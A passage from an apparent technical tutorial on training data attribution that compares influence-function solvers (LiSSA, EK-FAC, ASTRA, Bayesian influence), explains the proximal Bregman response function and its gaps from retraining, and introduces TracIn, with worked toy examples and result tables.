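where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian on a random batch of training examples, $\lambda$ is the damping, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor that keeps the series from blowing up. After enough steps, $\alpha u_j$ approximates $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}v$. Koh and Liang used one random example per step and averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps. That made 50,000 single-example products, fewer than the 55,000 examples in the training set, and the resulting scores still matched retraining closely. Even a single run picked out the most influential examples.

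How fast LiSSA converges depends on the Hessian's eigenvalues. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in which it only scales a vector. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, which equals the curvature in that direction, and the inverse Hessian divides by it. With no damping and $\alpha = 1$, ten terms of the series recover 99.9% of the answer in a direction with eigenvalue 0.5, but a thousand terms recover only 63% in a direction with eigenvalue 0.001.

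Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, showed how to set LiSSA's $\alpha$, batch size and number of steps from the largest eigenvalue and the sum of all the eigenvalues, which can be estimated with Hessian-vector products. With damping of 5, they recommend at least 150 steps for ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million parameters, and 2,000 for the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral. Smaller damping would require more steps. They also showed that LiSSA can fail to converge if the batches are too small, which may explain some of its poor reputation. For language models, a single sequence is usually a large enough batch, because every token counts towards the batch size.

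### Flat and downward-curving directions

Conjugate gradients and LiSSA both assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction. In neural networks, most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero, so dividing by them magnifies small errors in the gradients. Some are negative, because training rarely stops at an exact minimum. The function that conjugate gradients minimises then has no lowest point, and the terms of LiSSA's series grow instead of shrinking.

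Damping adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. This keeps the division stable where the curvature is slightly above zero, but it makes the scores depend on $\lambda$. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.001, the inverse multiplies the gradient by about 91 when $\lambda$ is 0.01 and about 909 when it is 0.0001.

A small $\lambda$ leaves strongly negative eigenvalues negative. In experiments with a ResNet, Schioppa and colleagues found a smallest eigenvalue of about −5, while their regularisation was of the order of $10^{-4}$. Raising the damping to 5.1 would make every eigenvalue positive, but it would distort the result. The direction with eigenvalue −5 would get the largest multiplier, 10, while directions with eigenvalues 0.001 and 0.1 would get almost the same multiplier, 0.196 and 0.192. The next section covers how damping this strong changes the question being answered.

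### Replacing the Hessian

The usual remedy for negative eigenvalues is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, $G$. A network's parameters determine its outputs, and the outputs determine the loss. $G$ keeps the curvature of the second stage but treats the first as a straight line:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top B_i J_i$$

Here $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on example $i$ with respect to the parameters, and $B_i$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. For the usual losses, $B_i$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $G$ has none either, and $G + \lambda I$ is invertible for any positive $\lambda$.

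Suppose a network with one parameter outputs $\theta^2$, the target is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta^2 - 1)^2$. The true second derivative is $4\theta^2 + 2(\theta^2 - 1)$, and Gauss-Newton keeps only the $4\theta^2$. At $\theta = 0.5$, the true curvature is −0.5 and the Gauss-Newton value is 1. At $\theta = 1$, where the prediction equals the target, both are 4. The two matrices therefore agree when the model fits its training data closely, but can differ a lot otherwise.

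$G$ is as large as the Hessian, so a large model needs either an iterative solver or a simpler matrix. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) simplifies $G$ by ignoring interactions between layers, which leaves one block for each layer. Within a layer, it treats the inputs as statistically independent of the gradients at the layer's outputs. The block then becomes a Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, in which every entry of $A$ multiplies a full copy of $S$. $A$ describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and $S$ describes how its output gradients do.

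The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so one only has to invert the two small matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights (ignoring biases), and its block of $G$ has a trillion entries, whereas K-FAC stores two matrices of a million entries each. The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but remeasures the curvature along each one, which adds another million numbers. EK-FAC also makes damping easy, since one adds $\lambda$ to each measured value.

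Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters, though only for the feed-forward layers. They first compared it with LiSSA on small networks and on an 810-million-parameter language model. Because retraining would have taken too much compute, they tested both methods against the effect of reweighting an example while keeping the model close to its trained state. EK-FAC estimated this effect about as well as LiSSA did, and was orders of magnitude faster with several queries because LiSSA has to repeat its calculation for each one. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) applies a damped version of EK-FAC to study how language models learn grammar.

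EK-FAC's assumptions can make influence scores less accurate. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) compared the successive simplifications on small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, and found that matrices closer to the true Hessian consistently gave better influence scores. K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues caused most of the loss in accuracy, which supports EK-FAC's correction of them. Granziol and Juarev found a larger problem in mid-sized language models, where ignoring interactions between layers caused an error in the curvature about as large as the curvature itself. That error need not change the ranking of training examples by the same amount.

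Schioppa and colleagues favour keeping only the directions whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value and holding the parameters fixed in all others. This excludes the near-zero eigenvalues from the calculation. The Arnoldi iteration finds the directions to keep by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian and removing each result's overlap with earlier ones.

The Arnoldi method keeps only the directions of highest curvature, which stabilises the inverse but may discard the most useful part of it. Klochkov and Liu point out that the inverse Hessian shrinks a gradient most in those directions. Using a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, they compared ten factual sentences with paraphrases of each. Plain gradients made unrelated sentences look too similar, and applying the inverse made the paraphrases stand out more. They suggest that the high-curvature directions carry general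 features such as sentence structure, while the flatter ones carry specific content. Ten pairs are few, but the flatter directions also mattered in a separate retraining test, described below.

The simplest option is to replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, which reduces the score to the dot product of the two gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues evaluate three methods: this one, a Kronecker factorisation, and TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients. Using the identity requires no solver, but it can give an example's score the wrong sign, as the previous section showed. In Grosse and colleagues' comparison, it agreed less well with the reference than EK-FAC or LiSSA did, and the training texts it ranked highest had no noticeable relationship to the query.

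### How much better solvers help

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, combined the speed of EK-FAC with the accuracy of an iterative solver. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer and repeats

$$u_{k+1} = u_k - \alpha(P + \tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\left[(\tilde G_k + \lambda I)u_k - v\right]$$

where $P$ is the EK-FAC matrix, $\tilde\lambda$ is its damping, and $\tilde G_k$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian on a random batch. The bracket measures how far $u_k$ is from solving the equation. Multiplying by the inverse of the EK-FAC matrix lengthens the steps in flat directions, where LiSSA is slow. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, while LiSSA can take thousands.

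To test the scores, Wang and colleagues retrained models on 100 random halves of the training data. They summed the influence scores of the examples in each half to predict the model's output on a query, then computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. This tests the removal of many examples at once rather than just one.

ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores of several independently trained models often raised this to 0.6. It beat EK-FAC in almost every setting. The largest gain was for ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, where EK-FAC scored 0.25 and ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6. EK-FAC makes further simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers, which leave more room for error. Checking the scores for GPT-2, the language model in these tests, took 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

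Wang and colleagues also restricted the solution to high-curvature directions in two image tasks, and agreement with retraining fell, which is evidence against keeping only the leading eigenvectors. This result explains why stopping LiSSA early makes the estimates less accurate, because cutting the series off after $J$ terms has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping, which mostly affects the low-curvature directions.

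### Bayesian influence functions

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the inversion by sampling. The method starts at the trained parameters and takes small gradient steps with added random noise, while a penalty of strength $\gamma$ pulls the parameters back towards the start. At many points along the way, it records the losses on the training examples and the queries. The score for an example and a query is the covariance of their losses across these points, with a minus sign by the paper's convention. An example counts as helpful if its loss and the query's tend to rise and fall together.

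This works because the sampled parameters vary most in the directions where the loss is flattest. If the loss is roughly quadratic, their covariance is $(H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of the summed training loss. The covariance of the two losses is then, to leading order, the damped influence function. In the toy model with training values 1, 2, 3 and 10, the summed loss has a curvature of 4, so without the penalty the sampled $\theta$ has a variance of $\tfrac{1}{4}$. The gradients are −6 for the example with value 10 and −3 for the query with value 7. Multiplying their product by the variance gives 4.5, which matches the influence function's estimate. The full covariance is 4.53 because it also includes the effect of the two losses' curvature.

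On ResNet-9, the method matched EK-FAC's agreement with retraining, and did slightly better when the dataset was small, but took about five times as long. On a language model with 14 million parameters it did worse, scoring 0.110 against 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for the plain gradient product. The standard deviations were above 0.1, and 0.110 was the best result of a wide search over settings. On the largest model in the study, with 2.8 billion parameters, the method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for 400 training sequences and 18 queries, but Kreer and colleagues did not check its accuracy there by retraining. The conference slides for *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) list the method's limitations as a model size of about 3 billion parameters, a scale of 50 million tokens and the choice of settings.

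### Errors that more computation cannot remove

Solver error is the gap between the computed $s$ and the exact solution for the chosen matrix and damping. Running LiSSA or ASTRA for longer, with larger batches, reduces it. Other errors come from the approximation itself:

| Method | Largest model | Error that remains after unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|
| LiSSA (Klochkov and Liu) | 7 billion parameters | None in solving the damped equation |
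| ASTRA (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-2 | None in solving the damped equation |
| EK-FAC (Grosse and colleagues) | 52 billion parameters | Missing interactions between layers and within them |
| Bayesian influence (Kreer and colleagues) | 2.8 billion parameters | Possible bias in the sampling |

Even an exact solution may not predict the result of retraining because, as Schioppa and colleagues point out, a new training run need not end at the point whose movement the formula describes. Kreer and colleagues' results also suggest a limit that does not come from the choice of solver. In their ResNet-9 tests, EK-FAC, the sampling method and the plain gradient product gave consistent results within each random seed, but the scores varied substantially between seeds.

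In the earlier model with losses $\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(b-1)^2$, a more accurate inverse Hessian would not improve the influence estimate. At the trained parameters, (1, 1), the Hessian is half the identity matrix, which is easy to invert exactly. The second example's gradient there is zero, so its estimated influence is zero whatever matrix multiplies the gradient. But retraining from scratch without that example leaves $b$ at 0 instead of 1.

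## What the formula measures in a neural network

In a neural network, influence estimates often fail to predict the effect of removing an example and retraining. Basu and colleagues documented this in 2020, in networks ranging from a few dozen parameters to 25 million. In 2022, Bae and colleagues argued that the estimates accurately approximate a different quantity from the effect of retraining.

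### The mismatch with retraining

Basu and colleagues began with a flower classifier with one hidden layer of five units, small enough for them to invert the Hessian exactly. For the most influential sixth of the training examples, they compared the influence estimates with the results of continued training. With weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, the rank correlation was 0.97. Without weight decay the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Using an approximate solver instead of the exact inverse made only a small difference, so the solver caused little of the failure.

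For each larger network, they chose the test images with the highest loss and the median loss. They took the 40 training images with the most influence on each test image, removed them one at a time, and continued training from the finished parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the correlations between the estimated and actual changes in loss for networks with weight decay. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of ten kinds of object.

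| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.95 | 0.92 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

The deeper networks usually did worse, but for LeNet on MNIST, the choice of test image mattered more than the difference between many of the architectures. Weight decay did not always help. VGG13 on CIFAR-10 reached 0.79 without it and 0.67 with it.

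On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. When Basu and colleagues trained the finished network for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The reference was unreliable there too, because changes of that size could easily hide the effect of one photograph. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the reason for the fragility still unclear, and re-examined the metrics and procedures used to validate the estimates.

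### Starting point and damping

Bae and colleagues split the mismatch between retraining from scratch and the influence estimate into five parts. They start with retraining and change one thing at a time until they reach the estimate, and each part is the difference that one change makes.

The first change is to continue training from the finished parameters instead of retraining from scratch. The difference between the two results is called the warm-start gap. The influence function describes how a minimum near the finished parameters moves, so it matches continued training more closely than retraining. If the loss is strictly convex and training reaches the minimum, the gap is zero. In the earlier model with parameters $a$ and $b$, the gap is the second example's entire effect.

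The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian is equivalent to adding the penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\theta^s$ are the trained parameters. The penalty keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, most of all in flat directions. In a direction with curvature $h$, damping multiplies the estimated move by $h/(h+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the move shrinks by 0.1% where the curvature is 1 and by 99% where it is 0.00001. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because gradient descent makes little progress along flat directions in a short run.

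A difference in damping can look like a difference in solver quality. Koh and Liang reported that LiSSA gave more accurate results than conjugate gradients. Bae and colleagues found that the software had used different damping strengths for the two solvers, so they were solving different equations.

### Unfinished training

The non-convergence gap arises because training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Suppose the toy model with training values 1, 2, 3 and 10 stops at $\theta = 1$, well short of the mean of 4. Training to the minimum on all four values would raise $\theta$ to 4, while doing so without the 10 would raise it only to 2, so the 10 pulls the prediction up. If we instead compare the model trained to the minimum without the 10 to the stopped model, the 10 appears to pull the prediction down, because the extra training raises $\theta$ from 1 to 2.

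Bae and colleagues avoid this by replacing the training loss with a similar function that the finished parameters already minimise. The result is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF:

$$\theta_{\text{PBRF}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i(\theta) - \frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training set. Let $y_i$ be the network's output on example $i$ with parameters $\theta$, $y_i^s$ its output with the finished parameters, $t_i$ the correct label and $\ell$ the loss as a function of the output. Then

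$$D_i(\theta) = \ell(y_i,t_i) - \ell(y_i^s,t_i) - \nabla_y\ell(y_i^s,t_i)^\top(y_i-y_i^s)$$

This is a Bregman divergence. If we draw the tangent to the loss curve at the old output, $D_i$ is the height of the curve above that tangent at the new output. The usual losses are convex in the output, so $D_i$ is never negative, and it is zero when the output has not changed. Subtracting the tangent removes the slope that the loss still has at the old output because training was unfinished.

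For a squared loss, $D_i$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y_i-y_i^s)^2$, which does not depend on the label. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, minimising $D_i$ amounts to training on the finished model's probabilities instead of the labels. If that model gives a photograph a 70% chance of showing a cat and a 30% chance of showing a dog, $D_i$ is lowest when the new model gives the same probabilities, even if the label is "cat".

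The second term, $-\tfrac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)$, represents the removal by favouring a higher loss on $z$. The sum in the first term still includes $z$, and for that example the two terms combine into a constant push on the model's output in the direction that raises the loss. The predictions on the other examples and the third term, the damping penalty, limit how far the model can move in response.

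Without the second term, $\theta^s$ would be an exact minimum no matter how early training stopped, so the differentiation used to derive the influence function does not require training to have converged. The Gauss-Newton Hessian is also the exact curvature of the first term at $\theta^s$, rather than an approximation. In the earlier example of a network with output $\theta^2$, replacing the target with the network's own output at $\theta = 0.5$ raises the true curvature from −0.5 to 1, the Gauss-Newton value.

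### Gaps and errors

The influence estimate treats the PBRF's response to the removal as a straight line, which causes the linearisation error. An approximate solver then adds the solver error. The toy model stopped at $\theta = 1$ shows all five parts. The table uses damping of 0.25 and carries every training run through to its minimum:

| Calculation without the 10 | Final $\theta$ | Change from 1 | Difference from the row above |
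|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 2 | +1 | – |
| Continued training | 2 | +1 | Warm-start gap: 0 |
| Continued training with the damping penalty | 1.75 | +0.75 | Proximity gap: 0.25 |
| PBRF | −1.25 | −2.25 | Non-convergence gap: 3 |
| Influence estimate, solved exactly | −0.8 | −1.8 | Linearisation error: 0.45 |
| Influence estimate, three terms of LiSSA | −0.71 | −1.71 | Solver error: 0.09 |

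The first and last rows have opposite signs, but most of the disagreement comes from the non-convergence gap rather than from a failure of the formula.

Bae and colleagues reserve the word "error" for the last two parts. Once we have chosen the PBRF as the target, there is one correct answer, and we could reach it with more computation by minimising the PBRF's objective directly. More computation would not close the first three gaps, because each lies between exact answers to different questions. One question is what the model would have become without the example, and another is what it would become if we now trained it further without the example. Damping fits this distinction less naturally, because people usually add it to keep the calculation stable, and few would ask for the effect of removing an example under a penalty of exactly 0.001.

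### The test with 20 deletions

To measure the five parts, Bae and colleagues trained each network on all its data and then removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. The runs from scratch started from the original initial parameters and lasted one and a half times as long as the original training. They followed the original batch order up to the point where the original training had ended. The continued-training and PBRF runs started from the finished parameters and lasted half as long as the original training.

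Bae and colleagues measured each part as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. For LeNet on MNIST, the three gaps were 7.4, 5.4 and 3.7, while the linearisation and solver errors were each at most 0.001. For penalised logistic regression, all five parts were zero to three decimal places. The errors were largest for the only language model, a two-layer transformer. Its gaps were 58, 31 and 62, its linearisation error was 5.0 and its solver error was 3.3. Together, the errors were about a quarter of the smallest gap, so the claim that only the gaps matter is weaker for this model than for the image networks.

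They also compared the influence estimates with the changes in test loss under each definition of removal. These are the correlations on MNIST, where the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a plain network of fully connected layers:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
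| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty deletions are enough to show that the estimates track the PBRF far better than they track retraining, but too few to rule out any relationship with retraining. If we treat the deletions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the MLP's correlation of 0.22 with retraining runs from about −0.25 to 0.60, while the interval for its correlation of 0.98 with the PBRF runs from 0.95 to 0.99. The correlation of −0.55 deserves little weight. A few extreme values probably produced it, since the rank correlation for the same comparison is 0.01, and an appendix gives −0.10 for what appears to be the same experiment.

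Basu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 for their small network under continued training, while no network here exceeds 0.51. This may be because Basu and colleagues removed the 40 examples with the highest scores, whereas Bae and colleagues removed examples at random. A random example usually has a tiny effect, which chance differences between runs can easily hide.

The two papers' results also differ on whether it matters where retraining starts. Basu and colleagues reported that retraining from scratch and continued training gave similar parameters and correlations. Bae and colleagues found that the warm-start gap was one of the two largest parts for every network they trained on MNIST. Weight decay may account for some of this difference, since Bae and colleagues found that increasing it shrank all five parts.

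### The case for the PBRF

Researchers can check their approximations against the PBRF. An influence estimate could differ from the result of retraining because of the solver, the damping or the length of the second run, but it can differ from the PBRF only because of the linearisation or the solver. Computing the PBRF takes some further optimisation from the finished parameters without retraining from scratch, which makes it practical for larger models. Grosse and colleagues used it as the reference to compare EK-FAC with LiSSA. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a "classical" way to define influence functions without unrealistic assumptions.

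Bae and colleagues also found direct evidence that extra training distorts the usual comparison. They continued training twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and added the difference between the two results to the finished parameters. In the toy model stopped at 1, this gives $1 + (2-4) = -1$, close to the PBRF's −1.25. For the MLP on MNIST, the correlation between the influence estimates and the outcome rose from 0.21 under ordinary continued training to 0.73 with this method. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, it rose from 0.05 to 0.69. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from the extra training, which is unrelated to the removed example.

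Some uses of influence scores don't depend on retraining. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of their MNIST training images and ranked every image by its PBRF effect on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions gave similar results.

### Why it may be the wrong question

Influence estimates agree with the PBRF partly because of how Bae and colleagues constructed it. They added the damping penalty because the estimates use damping, and they chose the first term so that the finished parameters would be a minimum. When the damping strength $\lambda$ is much larger than the curvature, the estimate and the PBRF agree almost perfectly because both reduce to a small step along the removed example's gradient. Both are then further from what continued training would do. A high correlation with the PBRF is therefore good evidence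 that someone has computed the formula correctly, but not that the formula measures something worth knowing.

Someone who asks where a behaviour came from usually wants to know whether the model would have acquired it without certain examples. The PBRF starts from a model that has already learned from those examples and pushes it away from them while holding its other predictions in place. A model that learns something and then partly unlearns it can differ from one that never learned it. In the model with parameters $a$ and $b$, the second example determined $b$, but it has a zero gradient and therefore no PBRF effect. For the same reason, if a model has learned a fact from one document so well that its loss on the document is close to zero, the document's PBRF effect can be close to zero.

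Grosse and colleagues use the PBRF as their target and acknowledge this limitation. Because the PBRF stays close to the trained parameters, they expect it to miss large changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of connected components that perform a particular computation) or a global rearrangement of the model's internal representations. They tested how well their estimates matched the PBRF, but not how well the PBRF captures what happens in training.

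Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the scores could be used to find the sentences from which a model learned a fact or grammatical pattern. They trained language models on a full corpus and on versions without the sentences that carried certain facts or patterns. For each fact that only the full model had learned, they looked up the ten most influential sentences. At most 35% of these sentences mentioned both of the fact's entities, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top sentences under one method mentioned only one of them. Such sentences may still have helped the model learn the fact, but it would often be wrong to treat the top ten as its sources. The scores did much better on one grammatical pattern, as in "There are few cars", where up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern.

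Researchers can still use influence scores to decide which changes to a dataset are worth testing. For example, Grosse and colleagues found that a training sequence's influence fell to nearly zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order from the query's. This suggested that a model trained on "A is B" will not learn "B is A", and other researchers later confirmed this in fine-tuning experiments. There is much less evidence that the scores alone, without such experiments, can predict what a change to the training data will do.

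### When only the finished model is available

Many people who want to trace a model's behaviour have only the finished model and cannot repeat its training. In *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) argue that these people should measure how sensitive the finished model is to a training example, because measuring how much the example contributed to the model requires the training algorithm.

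As the standard for this sensitivity, they propose continuing training with and without the example and taking the difference in the query's loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(q,\theta^+_{-z}) - L(q,\theta^+)\right]$$

Here $\theta^+$ are the parameters after further training on all the data, $\theta^+_{-z}$ are those after further training without $z$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random choices such as the order of the examples. The subtraction removes the effect of extra training, as in Bae and colleagues' two-stage version, and the average reduces the effect of chance. Wei and colleagues prefer this quantity to the PBRF because it uses an ordinary training loss, whereas Bae and colleagues tailored the PBRF's objective to match influence functions. Schioppa and colleagues take a similar view, that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps on a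 slightly altered loss.

The proposed standard is a harder test than the PBRF. Wei and colleagues applied it to small networks on four tabular datasets, an image network on CIFAR-10, and BERT, a language model, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They removed 50 or 100 examples from each dataset, one at a time, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The plain product of the two gradients was among the most accurate methods at first, but its accuracy fell as training continued. This makes sense, because after one short step the runs with and without the example differ only by a small multiple of the example's gradient, and curvature matters only later. Influence functions with conjugate gradients or LiSSA stayed more accurate over longer training, but they never reached the gradient product's highest accuracy. Every method agreed much less with the standard on the images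 and reviews than on the tabular data.

Averaging over more seeds improved the agreement in all cases, and 10 or 20 seeds gave most of the gain. The best length for the further training is still unknown, although the ranking of the methods depends on it. The approach also requires the original training data, so it does not apply to the many models whose developers publish the parameters but not the data.

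## TracIn: adding up the immediate effects of an example

Developers who train a model can save checkpoints and use them to follow how the query's loss changed during training. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses checkpoints to construct a score called TracIn. It requires only gradients, with no Hessian to invert, and the model does not have to reach a minimum.

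### The idealised score

Suppose that each training step uses a single example. Step $t$ uses the example $z_t$ and moves the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. To get the idealised TracIn score of $z$ for the query $q$, we take the fall in the query's loss at each step that used $z$ and add these up:

$$\text{TracIn}_{\text{ideal}}(z,q) = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z} \left[L(q,\theta_t) - L(q,\theta_{t+1})\right]$$

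A positive score marks a helpful example, as with the leave-one-out effect.

Over a run of $T$ steps, the scores of all $n$ training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss. Every step uses exactly one example, so a sum over examples is also a sum over steps, and all the intermediate losses cancel:

$$\begin{aligned}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{TracIn}_{\text{ideal}}(z_i,q) &= \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[L(q,\theta_t) - L(q,\theta_{t+1})\right] \\ &= L(q,\theta_0) - L(q,\theta_T)\end{aligned}$$

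The toy model's earlier run trains on 1, 2, 3 and 10 in that order, starting at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.5. The steps take $\theta$ to 0.5, 1.25, 2.125 and about 6.06, and lower the loss on a query with value 7 by 3.38, 4.59, 4.65 and 11.44. These four scores add up to 24.06, the total drop in the query's loss from 24.5 to 0.44.

The idealised score is impractical because it requires measuring the query's loss at every training step, so one has to choose the query before training starts. It also doesn't cover minibatches, where several examples together cause each change in the loss.

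### From loss changes to gradients

If a step is short, the query's loss changes by roughly its gradient multiplied by the movement of the parameters. In plain gradient descent, that movement is $-\eta_t\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t)$, so

$$L(q,\theta_t) - L(q,\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z_t,\theta_t)$$

TracIn therefore adds the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients to an example's score each time the example is used. This approximation ignores the curvature of the query's loss, which matters when steps are long. In the toy run, it estimates that the 10 reduced the query's loss by 19.20 instead of 11.44. Real training steps are usually much shorter. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) found that the relative error was generally below 10% for single steps of GPT-2.

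With a minibatch of $b$ examples, the step follows the average of their gradients, so the estimated fall splits into one term for each example:

$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

The main version of TracIn adds up these terms over every step whose minibatch contained $z$. Suppose the toy model is at $\theta = 4$ and takes a step on the minibatch (10, 1), again with a learning rate of 0.5 and a query of 7. The 10 gets a score of 4.5, and the 1 gets −2.25 because it pulls $\theta$ away from the query. The query's loss actually falls by 1.97. Splitting this fall equally between the two examples would credit the harmful one as much as the helpful one, a problem that Hammoudeh and Lowd point out for minibatches in general.

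Wang and colleagues also justify splitting by gradient with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It gives each member the average change it makes when it joins the possible groups of other members. If we approximate the query's loss as a straight line, an example changes it by the same amount whichever others are in the minibatch, so its Shapley value equals its TracIn term. They also derive a version that includes the curvature of the query's loss. This version gives the 10 a score of 3.94 and the 1 a score of −1.97, which add up to the actual fall in the loss.

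Most developers of large models use Adam instead of plain gradient descent. Adam scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients and carries forward part of the earlier gradients, so an example also affects later steps that don't use it. Pruthi and colleagues note that the formula should change with the optimiser. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared scores that assume plain gradient descent with the examples' true contributions under Adam. They report a correlation of about 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another. Their own version, which uses Adam's update rule but treats its running averages as fixed, had a correlation above 0.99.

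### From real steps to checkpoints

Calculating TracIn at every step would mean replaying the whole training run for each new query. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_k}$ instead, and call the result TracInCP:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\nabla L(q,\theta_{t_i})^\top\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})$$

TracIn's checkpoint formula relies on training visiting each example exactly once between checkpoints and on the learning rate $\eta_i$ staying constant in between. It also uses the gradients at a checkpoint in place of those at the earlier step that used the example, which is reasonable only if the gradients change little between the two. The formula leaves out the factor $1/b$, which doesn't affect the ranking if all minibatches are the same size.

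TracInCP scores every training example at every checkpoint, so two identical examples always get the same score. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that in the idealised version, their scores can differ by orders of magnitude because they are used at different times in training. Pruthi and colleagues consider TracInCP an improvement here, since the order of examples would change in another run. However, this also means TracInCP scores don't exactly describe what happened in the actual run.

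Many users go further and keep only the last checkpoint, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) does this to save computation but still calls the result TracIn. *Gradient-Based Data Valuation Improves Curriculum Learning for Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (2026) also sets the learning rate to 1. The score is then just the dot product of two gradients at the finished model, which *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, lists separately as Grad-Dot. This is the same as an influence function with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix, and it contains no information about the course of training.

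In the toy run, a single checkpoint at the end satisfies both of Pruthi and colleagues' stated assumptions, because training visits each example once at a constant learning rate. The scores still come out very differently:

| Example | Idealised TracIn | Gradient product at each step | Last checkpoint only | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.38 | 3.50 | −2.37 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 4.59 | 4.88 | −1.90 | 0.19 |
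| 3 | 4.65 | 5.03 | −1.44 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 11.44 | 19.20 | 1.85 | 11.44 |
| Sum | 24.1 | 32.6 | −3.9 | 12.2 |

Training on the examples 1, 2 and 3 helped at the time, because $\theta$ was below each one when its step began. By the last checkpoint, $\theta$ is above all three, so another step on any of them would move it away from 7.

Pruthi and colleagues warn that scores from the final model alone could be noisy, and they recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. In a small network trained on MNIST, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than scores from the last checkpoint did. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) follows similar advice, using three checkpoints that come after large drops in the validation loss.

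Wang and colleagues avoid checkpoints by computing the gradient products during training. They use quantities that each step calculates anyway, so this adds almost nothing to the running time. But they have to choose the queries in advance, as with the idealised score.

### Credit and marginal effect

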